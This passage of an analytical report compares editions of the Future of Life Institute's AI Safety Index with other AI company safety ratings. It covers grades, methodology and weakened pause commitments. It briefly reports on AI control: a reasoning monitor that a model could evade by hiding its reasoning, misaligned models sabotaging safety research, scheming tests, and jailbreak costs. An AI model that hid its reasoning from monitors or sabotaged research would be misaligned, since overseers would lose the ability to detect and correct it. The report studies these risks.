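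xAI did best in information sharing, with 2.20, where it benefited from publishing the standing instructions that it gives Grok. It did so after two controversies over alleged unauthorized changes to those instructions. Information sharing supplied about 0.37 points of xAI's overall score and current harms about 0.10. An average lets a company make up for a dangerous product with good disclosure, which may suit an index of company practices but is little use to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe.

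The Future of Life Institute partly addressed this in its July 2026 edition by adding an indicator on major safety incidents and how companies respond to them. xAI's newer model, Grok 4.3, scored 0.77 on AIR-Bench and 0.91 on HarmBench, compared with 0.40 on both for Grok 4. The panel still gave xAI another F in current harms, citing the images. If reviewers had relied on the benchmarks alone, xAI's grade might well have risen in the edition that followed the scandal.

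### Existential safety

In existential safety, the panel has to judge plans, research and early precautions because nobody can test how a company controls a system that doesn't exist. The table summarizes FLI's findings on three of the domain's four indicators, leaving out support for outside safety researchers.

| Company | Score | Strategy for controlling advanced AI | Control plan for AI used inside the company | Safety publications |
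|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.22 | None explicit, but regular research and planning | None public, but a commitment to address the risks at a later stage | 34 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.15 | None explicit, but regular research and planning | Early sketch without technical details | 30 |
| OpenAI | 1.00 | None explicit, but regular research and planning | None public, but a list of possible safeguards | 19 |
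| xAI | 0.40 | None, but has started to engage with the topic | None public | 0 |
| Meta | 0.33 | None, but has started to engage with the topic | None public | 6 |
| Z.ai | 0.33 | None yet, but says it is developing one | None public, but emergency procedures described in the survey | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.00 | None | None public | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | None | None public | 0 |

A score of exactly zero means every reviewer who graded the domain gave the company an F. Fortune's article on the results, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline, but Alibaba Cloud did as badly as DeepSeek, and Z.ai did as badly as Meta.

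No company scored above a D, though Anthropic came within 0.08 points of a D+. FLI gives a D for a weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans and little technical rigor, and a C for a basic strategy, even one with few measurable safeguards. The three leaders had published a lot about the problem. For example, a long technical report from Google DeepMind's safety team proposes two defenses against misaligned AI: training the model well, and building security around it in case the training fails. But FLI found no document at any of the three that explained how the company would make sure it could control AI at or above the human level.

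According to FLI, the leaders scored higher largely because they publish more safety research and have broader policies on managing risk. The top three companies rank in the same order by number of publications, but that number doesn't show how good the papers are or whether the company uses the results.

The leading companies still fell well short on the monitoring indicator. Staff often use a model before the public can, which FLI considers risky because a capable but misaligned model could sabotage safety research or gain access to systems it shouldn't. Google DeepMind had the most developed idea, an automated monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs that it is working against human control. The company conceded that this would stop working once a model could do such reasoning where the monitor can't read it. Anthropic promised that once AI could fully automate the work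 of its junior researchers, the company would explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. One reviewer objected that this is too late, because companies are not good enough at finding out what their models can do and could pass the threshold without noticing.

The panel also saw a contradiction at several companies, whose leaders speak openly about the risk of extinction or loss of control while racing to build the technology. One reviewer called this a "foundational hypocrisy".

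### What would count as a credible plan

FLI told the panel in detail what a company's strategy should contain. The technical part should be very likely to keep AI aligned and under control. The company should be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and stop it from escaping, and it should have decided in advance how to respond to serious warning signs.

A second part covers the period when AI catches up with people. The company should say exactly when it would stop developing or releasing a model, and how it will defend its systems against terrorists and hostile states before those systems become critically dangerous. The last part covers what comes afterward, including how the company would keep its insiders from using the technology to seize political power and how society would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

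The Future of Life Institute also looked for a numerical upper limit on the risk that control or alignment fails, and found none at any of the eight companies. In a statement the institute published with the grades, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, asks for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he describes as in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He says companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

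Russell doesn't say whether the companies' figures are annual, but they are far above his limit either way. A one-in-ten risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly a million times his limit.

No company could prove that it met this standard just by running its systems. To be 95% confident that the annual risk is below one in a hundred million, it would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure, added up across all its systems. Reactor engineers have the same difficulty, so they calculate the risk instead. They know roughly how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and they work out how likely enough of them are to fail together to cause an accident. Nobody has comparable figures for a language model, or knows how to divide one into parts whose failures can be counted.

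One objection to this domain is that its low grades reflect the state of the science more than the companies. If nobody yet knows how to control an AI system more capable than people, no company can have a plan that is very likely to work. FLI itself says that alignment and control remain unsolved.

The objection explains the lack of As and probably Bs, but not the lack of Cs, since a C requires no solution. It also doesn't apply to large parts of FLI's list. A company can say when it would stop, who decides, what happens after a warning sign, and how it monitors the models its own staff use without a scientific breakthrough.

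For the parts that do depend on unsolved science, FLI says companies should either present a credible plan for controlling such systems or make clear that they don't intend to build them. On this view, the lack of a known solution is no excuse, because nobody is forcing the companies to build these systems. The grade then reflects the gap between what a company is trying to build and what it can control, which the company can close by improving its control or scaling back its plans.

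The companies usually argue that giving up superintelligence unilaterally would achieve little. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing down or pausing, but only if their main competitors did the same under terms that everyone could verify. That is a reason to want an agreement, though it doesn't make any company's plan for controlling superintelligence more credible. FLI advises companies to renounce superintelligence, but its grade descriptions cover only the quality of a company's strategy, so a company that followed this advice would have no assurance of a better grade.

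## Whether grades from different editions can be compared

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) encourages readers to compare editions. Its July 2026 scorecard has a row of arrows showing which companies' overall grades have changed since December, and FLI keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. The table gives the overall grades and scores from all four editions, beginning with the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

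| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
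| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The arrows are a poor guide, because they follow the letters. OpenAI has a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, which took it from just above the bar for a C+ to just below. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and has no arrow. (In one passage FLI still gives OpenAI a C+ for 2026, but 2.28 is a C on its scale, and the scorecard has a C.)

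Several other changes are much larger, such as DeepSeek's rise and fall. Knowing how much FLI changed the index between editions helps in judging whether they can be attributed to the companies.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Graders on the panel | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

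Adding companies has not changed the other companies' ranks so far, because DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French open-model developer Mistral each came last in the edition that added them. Changes to the indicators and graders matter more when comparing grades between editions.

### New indicators and new graders

The 2024 edition is the hardest to compare with the others. For Summer 2025, FLI dropped indicators such as carbon offsets and data crawling and rebuilt the domain now called information sharing. In 2024 that domain covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements about catastrophic risk and two measures of transparency. FLI also deducted one grade step from any company that didn't engage with its survey. The 2025 version covers, for example, whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and how it reports serious incidents.

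The three leaders did far better on the new version. Anthropic went from a D+ to an A-, OpenAI from a D- to a B, and Google DeepMind from a D to a B. This domain alone added at least 0.28 points to Google DeepMind's overall score, more than the company's total gain of 0.21. Jumps of at least two letter grades at all three leaders seem to come mostly from the different questions, although companies also published more in those seven months.

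The changes for Winter 2025 were smaller. FLI removed two tests of how well models resist attack, one from the UK AI Security Institute and one from Cisco, because it could not repeat them on the newest models. It replaced them with the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments: the EU code of practice, companies' safety commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and FLI's own statement on superintelligence. FLI's short summary of the summer edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34 indicators, but the full list has 33. Going by the full lists for both editions, 31 indicators carried over, two were removed and four were added.

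FLI also moved the indicator on lobbying from governance to information sharing. (Social Media Today's description of governance, which includes lobbying, would have been accurate for the summer edition.) The summer panel had given lobbying a lot of weight. FLI reported that reviewers marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing AI safety laws, and noted that Anthropic and Elon Musk had given at least partial support to SB 1047, a California safety bill. After the move, governance scores rose by 0.84 for OpenAI, 0.80 for Google DeepMind and 0.43 for Meta, and fell by 0.88 for Anthropic and 0.65 for xAI.

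Some of this reflects real events. OpenAI had completed a restructuring that one reviewer considered "far better than expected", and Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing policy. But Anthropic had also become more open about whistleblowing, and its legal structure hadn't changed, so moving the lobbying indicator is the most likely reason for Anthropic's loss. The move also reduced the indicator's weight. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, lobbying would have fallen from 1/30 to 1/60 of the overall score.

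Only four people have served on every panel: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition because he lacked time. Before the Summer 2026 edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager of Oxford University joined.

Risk assessment grades offer a rough check on whether marking has changed, because the domain's six indicators were the same in the last three editions. Between Summer and Winter 2025, all seven companies' scores in this domain rose, by an average of 0.84 points. In Summer 2026, six of the eight returning companies got a lower letter grade and only Meta got a higher one. FLI says companies did more testing in late 2025, which explains part of the rise. The fall is harder to explain by companies' conduct, at least for the leaders, since FLI found that they had kept up their testing. Reviewers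 may have marked more strictly, or expected more from companies whose models had become more dangerous.

How strictly a panel marks affects Anthropic's score more than its lead over second place. That lead was 0.58 points in 2024, 0.54 in Summer 2025, 0.36 in Winter 2025 and 0.38 in Summer 2026. It is probably safer to conclude that the lead has narrowed since 2024 than that Anthropic improved from a C to a C+, although changes in the indicators affect the lead too.

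### DeepSeek, Z.ai and Chinese regulation

Between the two 2025 editions, DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and Z.ai's almost doubled, moving both companies from an F to a D. In the same period, FLI changed what it told reviewers about China.

In its summer report, FLI called its own method "rather Western-centric". The Index rewards voluntary policies and public documents, which are less common among Chinese companies, partly because China already regulates generative AI. The summer grading sheets did include short notes on Chinese rules, such as the requirement that AI services open to the public pass a government-supervised security assessment.

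The winter edition was the first with a systematic account of Chinese rules. FLI sorted them into binding national laws, binding local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, and summarized the relevant ones for each domain. It also explained that the voluntary standards matter because companies often adopt them in advance to get through government assessments.

The table shows how the two companies' scores changed in each domain, next to the average change for the other five companies that appear in both editions.

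| Domain | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Average change, other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.00 to 1.00 (+1.00) | 0.35 to 1.50 (+1.15) | +0.74 |
| Current harms | 0.85 to 1.67 (+0.82) | 1.00 to 1.00 (0.00) | -0.65 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.00 to 0.55 (+0.55) | 0.00 to 0.88 (+0.88) | +0.42 |
| Existential safety | 0.00 to 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 to 0.33 (+0.33) | +0.22 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.35 to 1.14 (-0.21) | 1.35 to 1.08 (-0.27) | +0.11 |
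| Information sharing | 0.00 to 1.74 (+1.74) | 1.00 to 1.92 (+0.92) | -0.19 |

Both Chinese companies gained most, relative to the other five, in information sharing and current harms. The Future of Life Institute says reviewers gave credit in these domains for legal duties to report serious incidents to the government and label AI-made content. If DeepSeek's scores in these two domains had stayed the same, its overall score would have been 0.59, still an F.

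DeepSeek seems to have changed too little to justify such a rise. FLI assessed the R1 model both times. The company answered neither survey and still had no published safety framework, yet its score for safety frameworks rose from zero to 0.55. FLI does list as progress that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about severe risks and that the company had helped write national standards. These steps are real but small compared with a gain of 1.74 points in information sharing.

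Besides the account of Chinese law, another change in method could have helped DeepSeek. In the summer, reviewers had singled the company out for failing attack tests at a very high rate, and FLI had urged it to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability". FLI then dropped both attack tests. The replacement set mixes tests of resistance to attack with tests of other behavior.

Z.ai had done more. It let outside testers publish their findings and had them test its models before wide internal use. It had started work on a plan for existential risk, and its leadership endorsed FLI's superintelligence statement. These steps are consistent with its gains in risk assessment, existential safety and information sharing.

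The new guidance also cannot explain much of the rise in risk assessment grades. FLI told reviewers that no binding national rule in China explicitly covered the most severe AI risks, which gave them little reason to raise any company's grade. xAI, an American company, gained more in this domain than either Chinese company.

DeepSeek's rise therefore seems to be mostly due to changes in how the grades were measured, while Z.ai's seems to reflect changes in both measurement and the company's conduct. Z.ai's F in summer 2025 also looks like an exception, since the company scored 1.11 in December 2024 and 1.12 in December 2025.

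The higher scores may still be fairer. A label on an AI-made image protects people equally well whether the company chose to add it or the law required it. But a company that was following the same rules all along hasn't become safer just because the panel now counts them.

In the Summer 2026 edition, FLI kept the account of Chinese regulation and added US state laws to the background material, but all three Chinese companies' scores fell. DeepSeek lost most of its earlier gain. FLI now wrote that each of these companies' ratings "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". Telling a panel about the regulations evidently doesn't raise scores by itself. The effect depends on how much credit the panel thinks compliance deserves.

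### Behind Anthropic's unchanged C+

A company's grade can also stay the same while the reasons for it change. The older graphic on Voronoi, which apparently uses the summer 2025 data, gives four reasons for Anthropic's C+: it ran the only trials of biological risk with human participants, it didn't train on user data, it led in alignment research, and it was a public benefit corporation. All four come from FLI's findings in that edition. By December, when Anthropic got another C+, two of them no longer applied.

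The trials were uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Anthropic's earlier trial tested whether Claude Opus 4, the model FLI assessed in the summer, helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. The winter edition assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. FLI found no uplift trial for that model and no longer counted the earlier one. Anthropic had also changed its user data policy in August 2025.

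FLI described both as areas of deterioration, yet Anthropic's overall score rose from 2.64 to 2.67. Its score in current harms, which takes user data into account, fell by 0.37. It gained 0.68 in risk assessment despite the missing trial, in line with the general rise in that domain. It also gained 0.50 in safety frameworks, which offset much of the loss in governance. A reader who saw both graphics would see the same company first with the same grade, but couldn't tell that half the reasons for it no longer applied.

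FLI has not since singled out another company for biological trials. In Summer 2026, it found no uplift trial at any of the nine companies for the models it assessed.

### The Summer 2026 results

FLI stopped collecting evidence for the latest edition on June 3, 2026. It kept all 35 existing indicators and added two under current harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use, a topic it had last graded in 2024. It also added Mistral to include a European company in the Index.

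| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
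| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic leads five of the six domains. OpenAI leads the sixth, risk assessment, because it tests for a wider range of dangers and works with more varied outside testers, although all three leading companies have a C+ there. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, meaning a model that hides its real aims from its developers, and for the ability to do AI research unaided, but reviewers also criticized its lack of an independent audit.

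Anthropic's governance grade rose from a B- to a B. The company told FLI in 2025 that it would soon publish its whistleblowing policy, and it has since done so. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have made theirs public. This is among the clearer cases of better conduct in the latest edition. OpenAI's governance grade fell from a C+ to a C, as reviewers found that its treatment of whistleblowers didn't match its policy.

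Meta's rise from sixth to fourth also seems to reflect changes at the company. It published a more detailed safety framework, ran more tests and answered FLI's survey, which it had not done in either 2025 edition. Reviewers noticed a more serious attitude to AI risk after a change in leadership. But Meta's grade for current harms fell from a D+ to a D-. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a jury finding of $375 million. FLI had just added its indicator on such incidents, so part of the drop may come from harms that earlier editions left out.

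xAI went the other way, from fourth to seventh, with an overall F. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and large gaps in its testing. But xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time. In 2025 its answers had given reviewers details of a whistleblowing policy that it hadn't published. Its governance grade has now fallen from a D to an F, and the policy itself may not have changed at all.

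Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework or why its leaders play down severe risks. A company with open models can do better on both.

Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, grades are even harder to compare over time because companies would be learning what FLI grades. A rising score could mean safer practices or just better survey answers.

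### Weaker promises to pause

The grades hardly show the most important change FLI reports, which concerns pausing. Pausing is the last resort in a safety framework and means halting development or release until the safeguards are good enough. All six companies in the 2024 edition had signed the Seoul commitments, which promised frameworks with conditions for pausing. In the summer of 2025, the panel complained that none had defined a trigger that outsiders could check.

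By June 2026, FLI found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped what they had promised:

- Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior.
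- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also backed away from its pause commitments, though FLI gives no details.

A company that promises to pause on its own has to stop at the danger point whatever its rivals do, whereas one whose promise depends on competitors can carry on as long as one of them does. Once every leading company has such a condition, nobody has to stop first, and reviewers fear a race to the bottom. The companies can reply that a pause by one careful developer would only let a less careful one take the lead, but that was just as true when they made their original promises.

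Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's grade also rose, OpenAI's was unchanged, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Anthropic's grade probably rose because the domain has four broad indicators, none of them specifically about pausing. Reviewers valued the new framework's more detailed thresholds and its provision for outside reviews, and their average grade went up even though Anthropic had loosened arguably the most important promise in the document.

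### What still holds in the January chart

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still first, second and third, and no company has scored above a C+. The gap between third and fourth place has narrowed from 0.91 to 0.69 points but is still wide. Anthropic's C+, Google DeepMind's C and Alibaba Cloud's D- are unchanged.

The other five grades are out of date. The difference is trivial for OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek have fallen from a D to an F, and Z.ai from a D to a D-, while Meta has risen to a D+. FLI's statement that Anthropic had the best score in every domain was true of the winter edition but no longer holds for risk assessment.

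The lower half of the ranking has also become more informative. In December, the five companies below the leaders were nearly tied. Now Meta is 0.44 points ahead of Z.ai, which is 0.23 ahead of xAI. Only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, 0.01 apart, are still nearly tied. The January chart ranks xAI above Meta, but Meta now leads xAI by 0.67 points, much more than the gap between them in December.

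## How other ratings order the same companies

Several other groups rate some of the companies in the chart, and they also rank Anthropic first among those companies. The rest of the order varies, partly because each group rates something different.

### What the other groups rate

SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, rates companies only on their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs that process, with the four areas weighted equally. The standard comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which helps explain why the top score is only 34%. A company that combined the best commitments from all 12 frameworks would score 51%.

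SaferAI's ratings put Anthropic first, one point ahead of OpenAI, which did better in two of the four areas. The assessment predates February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and weakened its promise to pause. According to FLI, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so Anthropic may no longer be first.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. In Aigazine's list of the individual scores, Anthropic has the highest score of the companies in the chart (46) but ranks fourth overall, behind IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which FLI does not grade.

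Zach Stein-Perlman alone produces AI Lab Watch, which scores companies on what they do to prevent AI catastrophes. It has seven categories, weighted from 27% for risk assessment down to 6% for planning (AI Lab Watch, 2025). The scores below are from July 2025, and FLI gives September 2025 as the last update. Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". The launch post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information.

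EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) rates 17 models instead of companies. Its criteria are respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and refusal of socially harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the only A, with 81 out of 100. EuroSafeAI labels the data preliminary. It describes four equally weighted dimensions but shows three scores for each model and averages those three for the overall result. The page is marked as last updated in the first quarter of 2026 but includes DeepSeek's V4 models, which FLI says came out after April 11.

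The table compares these scores with the Winter 2025 edition of the Index. For EuroSafeAI, it gives the average of each company's models.

| Company | Index, Winter 2025 | SaferAI | Stanford transparency | AI Lab Watch | EuroSafeAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 34% | 46 | 27% | 80 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 33% | 35 | 17% | 74 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 20% | 41 | 21% | 71 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 16% | 14 | 3% | 66 |
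| Z.ai | 1.12 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 1.10 | 21% | 31 | 5% | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | Not rated | 32 | 1% | 70 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | Not rated | 26 | Not rated | Not rated |

The numbers in different columns aren't comparable, because each group uses its own scale. SaferAI left out the three Chinese companies because they hadn't published frameworks.

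EuroSafeAI's company averages also hide differences between models. xAI's three models score from 60 to 71, and OpenAI's lowest model score is also 71, so the averages are little help in choosing between two particular models.

### How closely the orders agree

Five companies appear in the Index and in all three of the other company ratings. Ranked only against each other, they come out as follows:

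| Company | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI | Stanford transparency | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The January chart ranks xAI above Meta, but SaferAI, the Stanford team and Stein-Perlman all ranked Meta higher in 2025, as did FLI's panel in July 2026.

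A rank correlation puts a number on how well two orders match. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. The usual formula, Spearman's, is:

ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

The Winter 2025 Index has more companies in common with the Stanford rating than with any of the others, seven in all. Among those seven, Anthropic and Meta have the same rank in both. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud each differ by one place, DeepSeek by two and xAI by three. The squared differences add up to 16, which gives:

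ρ = 1 - (6 × 16) / (7 × 48) = 1 - 96/336 = 0.71

Of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven companies, 222 (4.4%) match the Index at least as well as the Stanford order does, so the agreement is probably not just chance. Almost all of it comes from both ratings putting the same three companies above the other four. Among the lower four, the correlation is -0.4, so the orders are closer to opposite than to identical.

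Even that negative figure means little, since nine of the 24 ways to order four companies would give a correlation of -0.4 or lower. Removing a single company can also change the result a lot. Without xAI, the correlation rises from 0.71 for seven companies to 0.89 for six.

### Why the orders differ

SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the Winter 2025 Index rates Google DeepMind 0.98 points above Meta, about a full letter grade. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what they measure. They read only the framework, so a company gets no credit for its safety research or the technical documents it publishes with a model. They also score firm promises higher than phrases like "we may consider".

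Meta does well on this standard because its framework sets out specific threat scenarios and the steps that could lead to them. It also contains more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion.

This explanation seems right but can't be complete, because the Index also scores safety frameworks in a separate domain, using indicators from SaferAI, and Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta there too, with 2.45 against 1.62. FLI's reviewers evidently judged similar material differently from SaferAI, perhaps because they cared less about discretionary wording. SaferAI's one-point margin is also small. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising Google DeepMind from 25% to 50% on three of them would reverse the order.

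xAI accounts for most of the mismatch between the Index and the Stanford rating. The company scored 2.20 for information sharing in the Winter 2025 Index, far above Meta's 0.85, but in the Stanford rating it has 14 points and Meta has 31. Both are measures of openness, but of openness about different things. FLI gives credit for publishing a chatbot's standing instructions, which xAI does, and for answering FLI's survey, which Meta had not done. None of FLI's ten indicators in that domain asks directly about training data or computing power. In the Stanford rating, 34 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model.

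Stein-Perlman places Google DeepMind above OpenAI mainly because of safety research, where it scores 56% to OpenAI's 37%. That difference accounts for 2.7 points of Google DeepMind's overall lead of just under four. AI Lab Watch also has no category for legal structure or whistleblowing, the subjects of the Winter 2025 Index's governance domain, where OpenAI scored 0.74 points higher than Google DeepMind.

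Tests of the models themselves can group the companies in yet another way. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker could get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Google DeepMind is in the leading group in every edition of the Index, but its model and xAI's both failed this test.

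Newer ratings of models are appearing quickly. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A day later, Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reported on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which models with published weights did worst.

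### Shared evidence

The ratings are not fully independent, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence. FLI takes the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, though its own panel gives the grades. For the Summer 2026 edition, SaferAI also supplied the evidence it had collected on each framework. For safety research, FLI starts from Stein-Perlman's list of papers, so if that list overlooks a company's work, the company could lose marks in both ratings. Some of FLI's benchmark results come from the Center for AI Safety. Two more of its benchmarks come from the Stanford center that publishes the transparency rating, although these benchmarks test models, while the transparency rating scores disclosure.

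FLI uses the work of SaferAI and Stein-Perlman in the Index's safety frameworks and existential safety domains. Without those two domains, Anthropic still comes first in the Winter 2025 edition with about 3.0, ahead of OpenAI at about 2.6 and Google DeepMind at about 2.2.

A more basic weakness of the company ratings is that they all depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well in all of them, even if its practices are no better than a quieter competitor's. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises and don't keep them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

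Most of the raters also start from similar concerns. FLI, SaferAI and Stein-Perlman all pay particular attention to catastrophic risks and look for many of the same precautions. FLI presented SaferAI's ratings alongside its own in its newsletter *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* The two sets of ratings partly rest on the same documents and the same idea of what a good framework contains, so they are not fully independent confirmations that Anthropic leads.

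EuroSafeAI's result is more independent because it comes from testing models instead of reading company policies. It is also narrow, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 tie on two of the three scores. Claude's five-point overall lead comes entirely from the third, where it has 74 and GPT-5.5 has 59.

### Whether companies can contest their scores

The Stanford team gives companies the clearest opportunity to respond. In 2023 it sent them their scores to rebut before publication. In later editions it asked companies to report on their own practices, and for 2025 it worked with them to clarify those practices and improve their disclosures. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports, while the team prepared them for Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

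This process can correct mistakes, but it also favors companies that put more effort into it. Wan and colleagues found considerably higher scores among companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team. Anthropic's lead over the other companies in the chart is more impressive because it didn't submit a report.

FLI surveys companies before the panel grades them, but its published method has no stage at which they can see or challenge draft grades. SaferAI's method doesn't mention one either. SaferAI's researchers check each other's scores and publish the reasoning behind all 780, with quotations from the frameworks, so a company can dispute a particular score afterward. FLI keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, which makes them much harder to dispute.

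## Whether first place means that Anthropic is safe

FLI's panel ranked Anthropic first, and four other ratings also place it above every other company in the January chart that they cover. It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic is safe, but that conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The evidence about the companies is true.
2. Companies with better documents and test results are safer in practice.
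3. The people behind the grades are impartial.
4. The best of the eight companies is good enough.

A ranking only compares companies with one another, so Anthropic could be unsafe even if the ranking is entirely correct. The ranking may also be wrong if the evidence is false or the graders are biased.

### Whether the evidence is true

The Future of Life Institute can't check most of what companies report about their internal work. In the July 2026 edition of its index, it writes that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation, given the stakes.

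The problem affects only some of the evidence. Researchers outside the companies ran the benchmarks, and anyone can read a published policy or look up a company's legal structure. But only insiders know how hard a company tried to bring out a model's dangerous abilities in testing, or what happened to an employee who raised a concern. An independent auditor could at least check the tests. According to the July reviewers, Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", although the company promises outside reviews of its risk reports in its latest safety framework.

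A dispute about Anthropic's severance agreements shows how hard some company statements are to check. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic alleges that Anthropic used concealed non-disparagement clauses in these agreements and backed off only after the public criticized OpenAI for something similar. The critic also calls a co-founder's public account of the clauses a lie, citing former employees who say the wording was explicit, not ambiguous. Readers would have to see the agreements to know who is right.

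Several facts make this less of a concern. FLI gives every company the same benefit of the doubt, and Anthropic would have to have made several false claims, in more than one domain, for OpenAI to belong in first place. A company caught lying about safety would also lose trust that it needs, and since November 2026 Anthropic has had public shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them. Still, assuming honesty helps companies that make many claims, as Anthropic does, more than companies that make few.

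### Whether good documents mean good practice

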